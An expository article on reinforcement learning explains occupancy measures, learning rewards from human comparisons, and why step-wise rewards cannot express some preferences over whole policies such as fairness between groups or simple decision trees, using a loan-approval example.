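# Learning human preferences over whole policies in reinforcement learning

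## Policies, rewards and preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots.

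A reward function usually scores one step at a time. People affected by a policy often also care about properties of the whole policy, such as whether it is short enough to read, whether an inspector can check it, and whether it treats two groups of people alike. Research on preferences over whole policies covers how to describe such properties, how to learn from people how much each one matters, and how to find a policy that has them.

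### A lender's decisions, step by step

One example is a lender that receives loan applications one at a time from people in two groups, A and B, and must approve or deny each one before the next arrives. Research on fairness often uses this set-up. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), for instance, describes a simulated bank in which one applicant arrives per step and a neural network decides. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) formalizes lending in a way that also works here.

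The state is the current applicant's financial record and group, which is what the lender knows about them. The action is to approve or deny. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. "Approve anyone with a credit score above 600" is a policy, and so is "approve four in five applicants at random".

A step-wise reward, also called a Markov reward, is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Valdrighi and colleagues assign a reward of 0 to a denial, 1 − c to a loan that is repaid and −c to a loan that is not, where c is the cost of lending. If c is 0.6 and nine in ten applicants in both groups repay, an approval earns 0.4 nine times in ten and loses 0.6 once in ten, for an average reward of 0.3.

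The next state is the next applicant, whose characteristics can be affected by the lender's earlier decisions. In the simulated bank, credit scores change partly in response to past loan decisions and partly through drift that would have happened anyway. Because of this feedback, researchers treat lending as a sequential problem rather than a set of separate decisions.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

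return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting sets how much distant rewards count relative to near ones, and with γ below 1 it also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. If each approval earns its average reward of 0.3 and a denial earns 0, a lender that approves, denies and approves again has a return of 0.3 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.375 with γ = 0.5. Because applicants, and sometimes the policy's own choices, vary by chance, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over all the trajectories it might produce.

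### The occupancy measure

Much of the theory depends on a second form of expected return, which uses the policy's occupancy measure. This measure gives the expected number of times the policy makes each transition (state, action, next state), with later occurrences discounted by γ as rewards are. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines it over full transitions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the next state, which makes no difference in the small case below.

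In a simpler version of the lender example, the state is only the applicant's group, and the groups alternate forever (A, B, A, B, …). The discount factor γ is still 0.5. Applicants from A arrive at steps 0, 2, 4, …, so their discounted number is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Applicants from B arrive at steps 1, 3, 5, …, so their discounted number is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. We compare a lopsided policy, which approves everyone from A and a random half of B, with an even policy, which approves five in six applicants from each group.

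| Transition | Occupancy, lopsided policy | Occupancy, even policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies, lender approves | 4/3 | 10/9 | 0.3 |
| A applies, lender denies | 0 | 2/9 | 0 |
| B applies, lender approves | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.3 |
| B applies, lender denies | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |

The expected return is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by its reward. The lopsided policy earns (4/3 + 1/3) × 0.3 = 0.5, and the even policy earns (10/9 + 5/9) × 0.3 = 0.5. The two policies are equally good under this reward, although the lopsided one turns away half of group B for no commercial reason.

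Each column of occupancies sums to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some authors multiply every entry by (1 − γ) so that the entries sum to one and read as shares, the convention in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). On that scale group A has a share of 2/3, although half the applicants come from A, because discounting gives more weight to earlier applicants and the first is from A. The effect is large because γ is low. At γ = 0.99 the share of A would be about 0.5025. In a similar example from the economics survey, a machine starts in good condition and wears out, and discounting raises the share of the good state from 0.6667 to 0.6897.

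*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates the calculation of a policy's expected return into two stages. The first goes from the policy to its occupancy measure. The second goes from the occupancy measure to the expected return and is linear, so each entry contributes independently of the others. Any step-wise reward enters only at the second stage.

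The first stage loses little information about behaviour. As Karwowski and colleagues note, one can recover a policy from its occupancy measure in every state it ever visits. For example, the lopsided policy's approval rate for B in the table is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/3), or one half.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far we have assumed that someone has written down the reward, but for many tasks nobody can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People can recognise a good attempt, but it is hard to write a formula that identifies one from the robot's sensor readings. They instead learned the reward from people's choices, and this became the standard method.

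A policy can be trained from human preferences through three processes that run at once. The current policy acts and produces trajectories. A person sees two clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to the choices so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the learned reward. The updated policy produces new clips for the person to compare, and the cycle repeats.

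The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every option a utility u and makes the chance of preferring one option to another depend only on the difference:

P(option 1 preferred to option 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)))

The predicted probability of choosing the option with higher utility is 73% when the utilities differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. Christiano and colleagues set the utility of a clip to the sum of the learned rewards over its steps, and chose the reward function that made the recorded choices most probable. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. Adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change the predictions, so the data determine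 only differences in utility, and the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

The method spread because it needed little human feedback. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough for most of the video games and simulated robotics tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. This was partly because people compared short clips, whereas earlier researchers had asked them to compare whole trajectories. Using short clips was an engineering choice that let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

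Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the many later variants to a loop of two phases, reward learning and policy training. They also point out that engineers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies. Errors in the learned reward can also make policies worse. When Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on imperfect stand-ins for a true reward, harder optimisation first helped and then hurt in 19.3% of their experiments.

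For language models, the options are two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. The first is to train a model that can follow instructions. The second is to collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. The third is to train the language model using the reward model, which assigns one number to a complete answer, usually without discounting. This procedure is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result, but it is still the main way to train language models on human preferences.

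A complete answer is larger than a clip, but it is still one output of the policy. In the lender example, suppose each clip shows an applicant from A and then one from B. The lopsided policy produces the clip "A approved, B denied" half the time. The even policy produces the same clip about one time in seven, and the reverse clip just as often. Nobody can tell from the clip which policy produced it. A person who objects to the lopsided policy objects to how often it approves applicants from A and from B, which a single clip can't show.

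### Attributes of a whole policy

A whole-policy attribute is a property that one can assess only for the policy as a whole. These attributes fall into two kinds, depending on what one must examine to assess them.

Structural attributes concern how a policy is written down. The clearest examples are decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to the state and have an action at each leaf. Suppose a lender's tree has two leaves, approving applicants whose credit score exceeds 600 and denying everyone else. If the lender adds a test of whether applicants above 600 have an income over 40,000, but approves them either way, the tree has three leaves and is harder to read. It still makes the same decision about every applicant, so its occupancy measure is the same. Simplicity is therefore a structural attribute. Auditability, the ease with which an inspector can trace a decision back to its grounds,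 is mostly structural too.

Behavioural attributes describe what a policy does across all its runs. The main example is fairness between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues define unfairness as the difference in the average benefit that the policy brings to two groups; a lender might compare approval rates. In the small example, the gap is 50 percentage points for the lopsided policy and zero for the even one. Expected return is also a behavioural attribute, and a lender will usually want to consider it.

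A policy's attribute vector is a short list of numbers that describes the policy in terms of these attributes, and the preference weights are another list that describes a person's priorities. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan policy scored on approval rate and fairness. A company with weights of 0.3 and 0.8 cares more about fairness than about approving many loans. The paper presents an algorithm that learns such weights while it builds decision trees. It also makes the claim examined here, that "many desirable properties emerge from the overall structure of a policy" and not from its individual components. Milani, Zhang and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning cannot account for preferences about the whole policy because it improves a policy piece by piece.

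Milani and colleagues support the claim with two examples. One is a limit on the size of a tree, which does not break down into limits on its parts. If a tree can have at most eight leaves, its left branch can have six as long as the right has two. A rule allowing at most four leaves per branch would forbid that tree, even though it is within the overall limit. The argument seems right, and it applies to any budget that the parts of a policy share.

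Their other example is that people generally measure fairness in expectation, across all the paths a policy can take. This alone doesn't show that step-wise rewards are inadequate, because expected return is also an average across all paths, and step-wise rewards capture it by definition. Fairness differs because it compares two averages, so the value of one decision depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Approving a few more applicants from B makes the lopsided policy fairer and the even policy less fair. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) shows in simulated lending that a policy meeting a fairness constraint at every step can still widen the gap in credit scores between the groups over time.

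The opposing view is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton formulates as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On this view, a preference for fair or simple policies only shows that nobody has found the right reward yet. Lambert is more doubtful, arguing in *The Nature of Preferences* that a reward model at best compresses many-sided preferences into one number.

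A policy ordering ranks all policies from worse to better, with ties allowed. Every step-wise reward produces one by ranking policies by expected return. The reward hypothesis holds in this setting only if every ordering that a person might reasonably want can be produced by some step-wise reward. Subramani and colleagues prove that no step-wise reward produces certain orderings.

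## Why rewards for single steps cannot express some preferences over policies

Subramani and colleagues give their proof as part of a comparison of 17 ways to state an objective. A much smaller example, with one lender, two applicants and some arithmetic, is enough to show the basic problem.

### Equal treatment of two applicants

Suppose one person from group A applies for a loan, then one person from group B, and both are equally likely to repay. The lender wants to treat them alike. Approving both is acceptable and so is denying both, but approving only one is not. The step-wise reward is a for approving the applicant from A, b for approving the applicant from B, and 0 for any denial. A deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, has four options here. Without discounting, their returns are:

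| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | a + b | Yes |
| Deny both | 0 | Yes |
| Approve A only | a | No |
| Approve B only | b | No |

Ranking "approve both" above "approve A only" requires a + b > a, so b must be positive. Ranking "deny both" above "approve B only" requires 0 > b, so b must be negative. No value of b meets both conditions.

Neither discounting nor adding a reward for denials helps. The two acceptable policies together contain one approval and one denial for each group, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total return whatever the rewards are, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. The problem is that returns are additive, so approving the applicant from B adds the same amount whatever happened to the applicant from A, but the lender wants the value of that approval to depend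 on the other decision.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study a task with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. They compare the task to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns their task into the lender's. Any step-wise reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. They find that this holds for every discount factor and however actions affect the next state, so it also covers a lender whose decisions influence which group applies next.

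One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No reward for single steps makes these four better than all the others. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then a policy that goes left in some places and up in others is also optimal.

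### Policies that make the same decisions

A policy's return under a step-wise reward depends only on its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every such reward. A person may still have good reason to prefer one of them.

Suppose a lender denies every first-time applicant, and so never has a returning customer. Its written policy still has a rule for returning customers. One version approves them all, and another approves only those from A. An inspector would object to the second version. But the occupancy of every returning-customer state is zero, so any reward attached to those states does not affect either version's expected return. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, with two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches.

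An easy remedy is to start some runs in the unvisited states, for example by testing the policy on simulated returning customers. Those states then have positive occupancy, so a reward can take account of what the policy does there. However, the return now mixes results for real applicants with results for invented ones. The remedy also doesn't let a reward express a preference for equal treatment. Abel and colleagues note that rewards still cannot express the XOR task even if acceptable policies must be better from every starting state.

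Step-wise rewards also cannot express a preference for simpler policies. The two-leaf and three-leaf loan trees described earlier make the same decision about every possible applicant, so they agree in every state, including those that never occur. Every step-wise reward therefore gives them the same return, so none can favour the shorter tree.

Separate limits on the parts of a tree don't help either. In the earlier example, a tree could have at most eight leaves. Limits that allow six leaves on either side also allow six on both, for a total of twelve. As with the two applicants, parts of acceptable policies can be combined into an unacceptable one.

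Another idea is to treat each test in the tree as an action and give it a small negative reward. This penalises the average number of tests per applicant rather than the number of leaves. A large branch that few applicants reach would add almost nothing to the penalty, although an inspector would still have to read it. Most research on what rewards can express does not consider the size of a policy. Abel and Ho (2026) remark in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that description length has been "somewhat absent" from this research so far.

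### Checking whether a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. The acceptable policies must all have the same return, and it must be higher than that of every other policy.
- A partial ordering of policies, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. An example is to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty.

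"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. It uses these because naming one best policy leaves too much out. On a grid with a goal and a fire, for example, naming the best policy doesn't distinguish an agent that stands still from one that walks into the fire. Theorem 4.1 states that for each kind of task, there is at least one combination of environment and task that no step-wise reward can realise. The XOR case, in which the agent should take the same action in two states, proves this for all three kinds, so ranking trajectories instead of policies doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose "approve A, approve B" and "deny A, deny B" must both rank above the two runs with unequal actions. The first requirement means approving B must earn more than denying B, and the second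 means the reverse.

This is a claim that such cases exist, and it leaves open how common they are. Abel and colleagues also provide a way to check any particular case. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
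3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every fringe policy to fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards realise the task. Otherwise no step-wise reward does.

Since returns are linear in the rewards, step 4 is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. In the earlier example where applicants from A and B alternate and γ is 0.5, approving everyone from A has an occupancy of 4/3 and approving everyone from B has an occupancy of 2/3. If a denial earns 0, the conditions for equal treatment are:

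4a/3 + 2b/3 = 0

4a/3 + ε ≤ 0

2b/3 + ε ≤ 0

Adding the last two lines gives 4a/3 + 2b/3 + 2ε ≤ 0. By the first line, this means 2ε ≤ 0. The margin ε therefore can't be positive, so no reward for single steps can express these preferences.

Checking the fringe is enough because one can turn any policy that isn't optimal into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, with each change an improvement. So if a suitable reward exists, every acceptable policy must be reachable from every other through such single changes, without leaving the acceptable set. This gives a test that one can do quickly by hand. The set containing only "approve both" and "deny both" fails it because the two policies differ in two states, and changing either state first gives a policy that approves one and denies the other, which is outside the set.

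The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the problem can be huge. With twenty states and two actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies to rank. The answer also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A lender that doesn't know its future applicants may therefore be unable to choose a reward for a task, even if a suitable one exists for each market it might face.

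*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* tested how often rewards fail by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and checking whether each set had a suitable reward. The default environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. The experiments varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward.

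Sets whose policies differ in more states were less often expressible, and this was the clearest trend. Fewer sets were also expressible when the acceptable policies had to tie exactly than when they only had to have higher returns than the rest. For example, suppose the lender accepts anything except denying both applicants. An exact tie needs a + b = a = b, which forces both rewards to zero, so denying both would tie with the acceptable policies. Without the tie requirement, a = b = 1 works, because the acceptable policies return 2, 1 and 1 and denying both returns 0.

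These fractions don't estimate how often single-step rewards fail to express real preferences, because people don't choose acceptable policies at random, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. The result on spread still suggests that whole-policy preferences may be hard to express with such rewards, because equal treatment and "always the same direction" both group together policies that differ in many states.

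The method can be useful when a suitable reward exists. In a small grid world where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time, Abel and colleagues wanted the agent to learn either of two policies that were very cautious near a fire. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them using the reward that their method designed. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm learned a slightly different policy.

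### Objectives that combine several rewards

Skalse and Abate replace single counterexamples with a general condition. Suppose a lender keeps several step-wise rewards, one for profit and one for each loan to group B, and ranks policies by some rule applied to their expected returns. Theorem 1 concerns when a single step-wise reward can reproduce that ranking of all policies. It can do so only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

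R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The lender must therefore trade off profit against loans to B at the same rate for every policy. The proof uses the fact that the original returns and the return of the single reward are all linear functions of the occupancy measure. If the ranking depends only on the original returns, then two occupancy measures that give the same original returns must also give the same single return. Since the single return is linear and depends on the occupancy measure only through the original returns, it must be a weighted sum of them.

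The theorem rules out most of the ways in which people combine goals:

| Objective | Version for a lender | When one reward is still enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | More loans to B always come first, and profit only breaks ties | Apart from rewards that never matter, all rewards rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Worst case | Rank policies by the lowest of several returns | The same return is lowest for every policy |
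| Targets | Count how many targets a policy meets | No policy can change whether it meets a target |
| Constraint | Maximise profit as long as loans to B reach a target | The target is out of reach or always met, or both rewards rank policies alike |

Research on fairness often applies the worst-case objective to the worse-off group. The gap between two groups' approval rates also can't be written as a weighted sum. More loans to group B narrow the gap when B's approval rate is lower and widen it when B's rate is higher, but a weighted sum must treat those loans as either always good or always bad.

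John Harsanyi proved a similar result in economics in 1955. If a group's preferences under risk depend only on its members' expected utilities, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate extend the argument to reinforcement learning, where there may be infinitely many trajectories and policies cannot produce every distribution over them.

Skalse and Abate also prove a result about risk. A cautious lender might prefer a guaranteed profit of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no step-wise reward's return equals such a curved function of another reward's return over all conceivable trajectories. This is because, if two rewards rank all trajectories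 in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

Preferences about what remains possible are a less severe case. For example, a regulator might want borrowers always to be able to qualify for credit again, even if they never apply. If the environment is fully known, some step-wise reward can express this preference, because a designer can list the states from which a borrower can still qualify. But Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, no single reward can express such a preference in every environment.

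The method of Christiano and colleagues fits one step-wise reward to human choices. If those choices reflect a target or a gap, the fitted reward will be wrong however many comparisons people make. There is some evidence that people judge in this way. Abel and colleagues cite work by MacGlashan and co-workers, who found that the rewards people give an agent tend to depend on its entire policy and not just on its current state. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a lender would lose by settling for the best step-wise approximation.

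### Can a reward simply pick out the best policy?

A defender of step-wise rewards can reply that nobody needs a correct ranking of all policies. The lender needs only one good policy, and any deterministic policy can be made optimal by a reward of 0 for the action it would take in each state and −1 for any other action. Skalse and Abate accept this point, and say that it makes the question "rather trivial". The impossibility results therefore concern sets and orderings of policies, and they don't show that any particular deterministic policy cannot be made optimal.

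The reply is correct but of limited use, because the lender must already know which policy it wants in order to write down such a reward, and then there is nothing left to learn. Training in a complex environment also rarely reaches the optimum, so it matters how the reward ranks imperfect policies. This is why Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly.

The recipe also fails for policies that choose at random. The earlier policy randomly approves five in six applicants from each group, so it can be optimal only if approving and denying are equally good in both states. But then every policy is optimal, including the lopsided one that approves everyone from A and half of B. A step-wise reward always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out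 that a goal with a constraint may have only random optimal policies. If a lender can fund only half of its applicants and can't tell them apart by risk, the fair policy is to choose among them at random.

A deeper objection is that ranking policies is the wrong way to describe a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises the concern that if behaviour defines the goal, an intelligent agent has little left to compute, since it only has to carry out the policy that defines the goal. This is a fair objection to a hand-written list of acceptable policies, but a weaker one to attributes, because "keep the gap below five percentage points" is a clear goal even to someone who doesn't know which policies achieve it.

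### Adding history to the state

The most useful reply is that the lender described the state too narrowly. A step-wise reward depends on the current state, but the designer decides what the state contains. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. No step-wise reward can express this rule if the state records only current requests, but one is easy to write if the state also records unserved requests.

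The same fix works for equal treatment. If the state includes the lender's last decision about an applicant from A, the reward can be 1 whenever the next decision about an applicant from B matches it. With alternating groups and γ = 0.5, "approve both" and "deny both" each earn 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and the two unequal policies earn 0. Bowling and colleagues also report that a simple procedure for building a larger state resolves the XOR case.

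The number of states grows with the amount of history each state must store. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that storing the full history can increase the number of states up to (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| is the original number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the number of steps. For two states, two actions and twenty steps, that is about a trillion. Often a summary of the history is enough. For example, the paper's method for combining objectives with different discount factors adds only one number per objective to the state.

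A common tool for history-dependent rewards is the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which events have happened and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to let such rewards be assigned step by step. A standard reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can store the last decision but not an unlimited count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that need counting, such as comparing the number of approvals in A and B.

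Even a larger state only records what happened in one run, while preferences about probabilities depend on what happens across many possible runs. For example, the reward for matching decisions gives the same return to a policy that approves a random half of each group, which has an approval gap of zero, and to the lopsided policy, which has a gap of 50 percentage points. Decisions about A and B match half the time under both policies, so both have a return of 1/3.

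A running count of approvals in each group would distinguish these two policies if the run is long. After thousands of applicants, the share approved in each group is close to that group's probability of approval, so a reward based on the count comes close to a reward for equal rates. This may be good enough for a large lender, but it isn't for short runs and rare decisions.

The problem is clearest when there is only one decision. Suppose the lender has money for one loan and two equally good applicants, one from A and one from B. Many people would consider a coin toss fairer than always choosing A or always choosing B. Any reward gives each outcome a value. The coin toss is worth the average of the two values, so it can't be worth more than both. This is true even if the reward depends on the complete history.

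A preference for low variance in profit has the same structure. Bowling and colleagues say that a larger state solves the problem in their example of a penalty on variance. It does let the agent choose the right action there, because the agent can see what it earned earlier. But the penalty still isn't an average over runs. Profit has no variance if it is always 0 or always 1, but it does if each is equally likely.

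A reward that depends on history still can't express a preference about the size of a decision tree. Two trees that make the same decisions produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and those histories don't include the number of leaves. A designer could add the tree's size to the state and subtract it from the reward. But the agent's loan decisions don't change the tree's size, so this amounts to scoring the finished policy separately from its decisions.

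### Are the excluded preferences reasonable?

If every excluded preference were confused, the reward hypothesis would lose nothing. Bowling and colleagues make this question precise. They neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis, and instead list the conditions under which it holds. In their account, a person compares probability distributions over histories. The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new:

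- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
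- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues proved that some step-wise reward represents a set of preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions, provided that the discount factor may vary from one transition to another. They checked the proof in the programming language Lean. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward still represents them, but it may depend on the whole history.

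A preference for equal treatment within a run violates only the last condition, temporal γ-indifference. The lender wants to approve B if it approved A and deny B if it denied A. Under this condition, the first decision can weaken the lender's preference between approving and denying B, but can't reverse it. Wanting consistent decisions is not irrational, and adding memory to the state fixes the problem, so the condition is best understood as a requirement on how the designer describes the state.

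The case for transitivity is strong. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives the standard argument that someone with circular preferences will accept a series of trades that each look good but together leave them worse off. Pooling several people's judgements can still produce circular preferences, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

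Completeness is more doubtful. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that virtues such as justice and mercy may not be comparable. Hamidi and Deacon go further and argue that evolution produces ways of life that no single scale can rank. Their argument is about living things in general, and a lender must still choose some policy. But a regulator may well have no opinion on how many extra loans would justify one more leaf in a tree, and a method that forces an answer will record a preference the regulator doesn't have.

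The most important disagreement is about independence. Suppose a lender wants the most profitable policy that approves at least half of the applicants from group B. Option Z earns a profit of 2 and approves every applicant from group B.

| Option | Expected profit | Approval rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40% |
| Y | 6 | 50% |
| Coin toss between X and Z | 6 | 70% |
| Coin toss between Y and Z | 4 | 75% |

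Without mixing, Y is preferable to X because X misses the target. When each is mixed with Z, both mixtures meet the target and the one containing X earns more, so the preference reverses, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and show that constraints can also violate continuity, because an option that only just meets the target fails it when mixed with even a tiny share of an option that misses it.

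Supporters of independence can point out that the lender's plan is unstable. If the coin selects X, the lender is following a policy it would have rejected at the start, and has a reason to switch to Y. Hamidi and Deacon defend constraints with an example from biology, where temperature or acidity beyond a certain limit is fatal. This supports hard limits, but it isn't a good argument against independence. An animal dies in a particular run, so a large penalty for death within that run can represent this kind of limit. A fairness target is different because it concerns an average. For example, a regulator who checks approval rates once a year has no reason to care which coin toss produced them.

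The single loan raises the same issue, because once the coin has chosen A, the lender does exactly what it would have done by favouring A. A supporter of independence will say that the two outcomes must be equally good unless the description left out some difference between them. The obvious difference is that the coin toss gave the applicant from B a fair chance. If that chance counts as part of the outcome, preferring a coin toss no longer violates independence. But a reward would then have to depend on the probabilities with which the policy acts, and the record of a run doesn't contain them.

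*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. A bonus for acting randomly then follows from the axioms instead of violating them. Whether a preference for lotteries is irrational therefore depends on which lotteries the independence axiom covers, and the mathematics of rewards does not determine which ones it should cover.

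The five axioms only compare distributions over histories, so a preference for the shorter of two equivalent trees violates none of them. Bowling and colleagues exclude this preference earlier, by assuming that policies with the same distribution over histories are equally good. This assumption also excludes preferences about rules for customers who never arrive. The assumption is natural if a policy matters only for what it does, but an inspector who has to read the policy, or a lender who expects its customers to change, has a practical reason to reject it.

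## Ways to represent a preference over whole policies

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, or ways to state an objective. In their comparison, one formalism can express another only if it can produce every policy ordering that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they prove whether the first formalism can express the second.

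Formalisms differ mainly in how much information about a policy they use to score it. In the table below, J(π) is the score of policy π, and f can be any function. Each row adds a preference that the rows above it can't express.

| What the score depends on | Formula | A preference that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory ξ at a time | J(π) = average of f(ξ) over all runs | The lender keeps its promises |
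| The occupancy measure m(π) | J(π) = f(m(π)) | An applicant from B has at least an even chance, and more is no better |
| The mapping from states to actions | J(π) = f(π) | The rules for customers who never arrive are fair |
| The policy as written | J(π) = f(written form of π) | The tree has few leaves |

### Scoring trajectories

A lender might tell a rejected applicant that it will approve them once they have paid off an old debt. Whether the lender keeps this promise depends on two decisions that may be months apart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives promise-keeping as an example of a preference that extends over time. A step-wise reward can express this preference only if the state records every promise, whereas a function of the whole trajectory can count the broken ones.

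A step-wise reward can express any function of the trajectory if one may transform each run's return before averaging. In the example where applicants from A and B alternate, suppose an approval earns 1 and a denial 0, with γ = 0.1. The return of a run that begins approve, deny, approve, approve then starts with 1.011, so its digits record the decisions. A second function can map these digits to any value. Subramani and colleagues use this idea in their proof but acknowledge that it needs unlimited precision. An ordinary computer number holds about 16 digits, so it could record the decisions for only about the first 16 applicants.

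If a utility function can value each trajectory separately, twenty applicants could require about a million values, one for each of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of decisions. Such a function is also hard to learn from what people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that this person values apples more. But a function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases fits the evidence just as well, and is useless for predicting what they will buy next.

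### Scoring the occupancy measure

Suppose the lender has a single applicant, from group B, and wants to give them at least an even chance of a loan. All chances of 50% or more are equally good, and all lower chances are equally bad. Let a be the value of the trajectory in which the lender approves and d the value of the one in which it denies. Always approving must tie with tossing a coin, so a = 0.5a + 0.5d, which means a = d. But always approving must beat always denying, so a > d. No function of the trajectory satisfies both conditions, because the average value either rises with every increase in the chance of approval or never rises with it.

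A function of the occupancy measure avoids this difficulty because it can equal 1 when the entry for approval is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. It can also express the approval gap, since the occupancy measure determines each group's approval rate.

Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of the occupancy measure are exactly as expressive as objectives that combine many step-wise rewards, J(π) = f(J₁(π), …, Jₖ(π)), where each Jᵢ is an expected return. The construction gives every transition its own reward, which is 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise, so the reward's expected return is the transition's entry in the occupancy measure. This takes |S| × |A| × |S| rewards, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For two groups and two actions that is 8, but for a thousand applicant profiles and two actions it is two million. Subramani and colleagues note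 that specifying and optimising so many may be infeasible. Some objectives need far fewer. The approval gap, for example, needs only four, one each for approvals and denials in each group.

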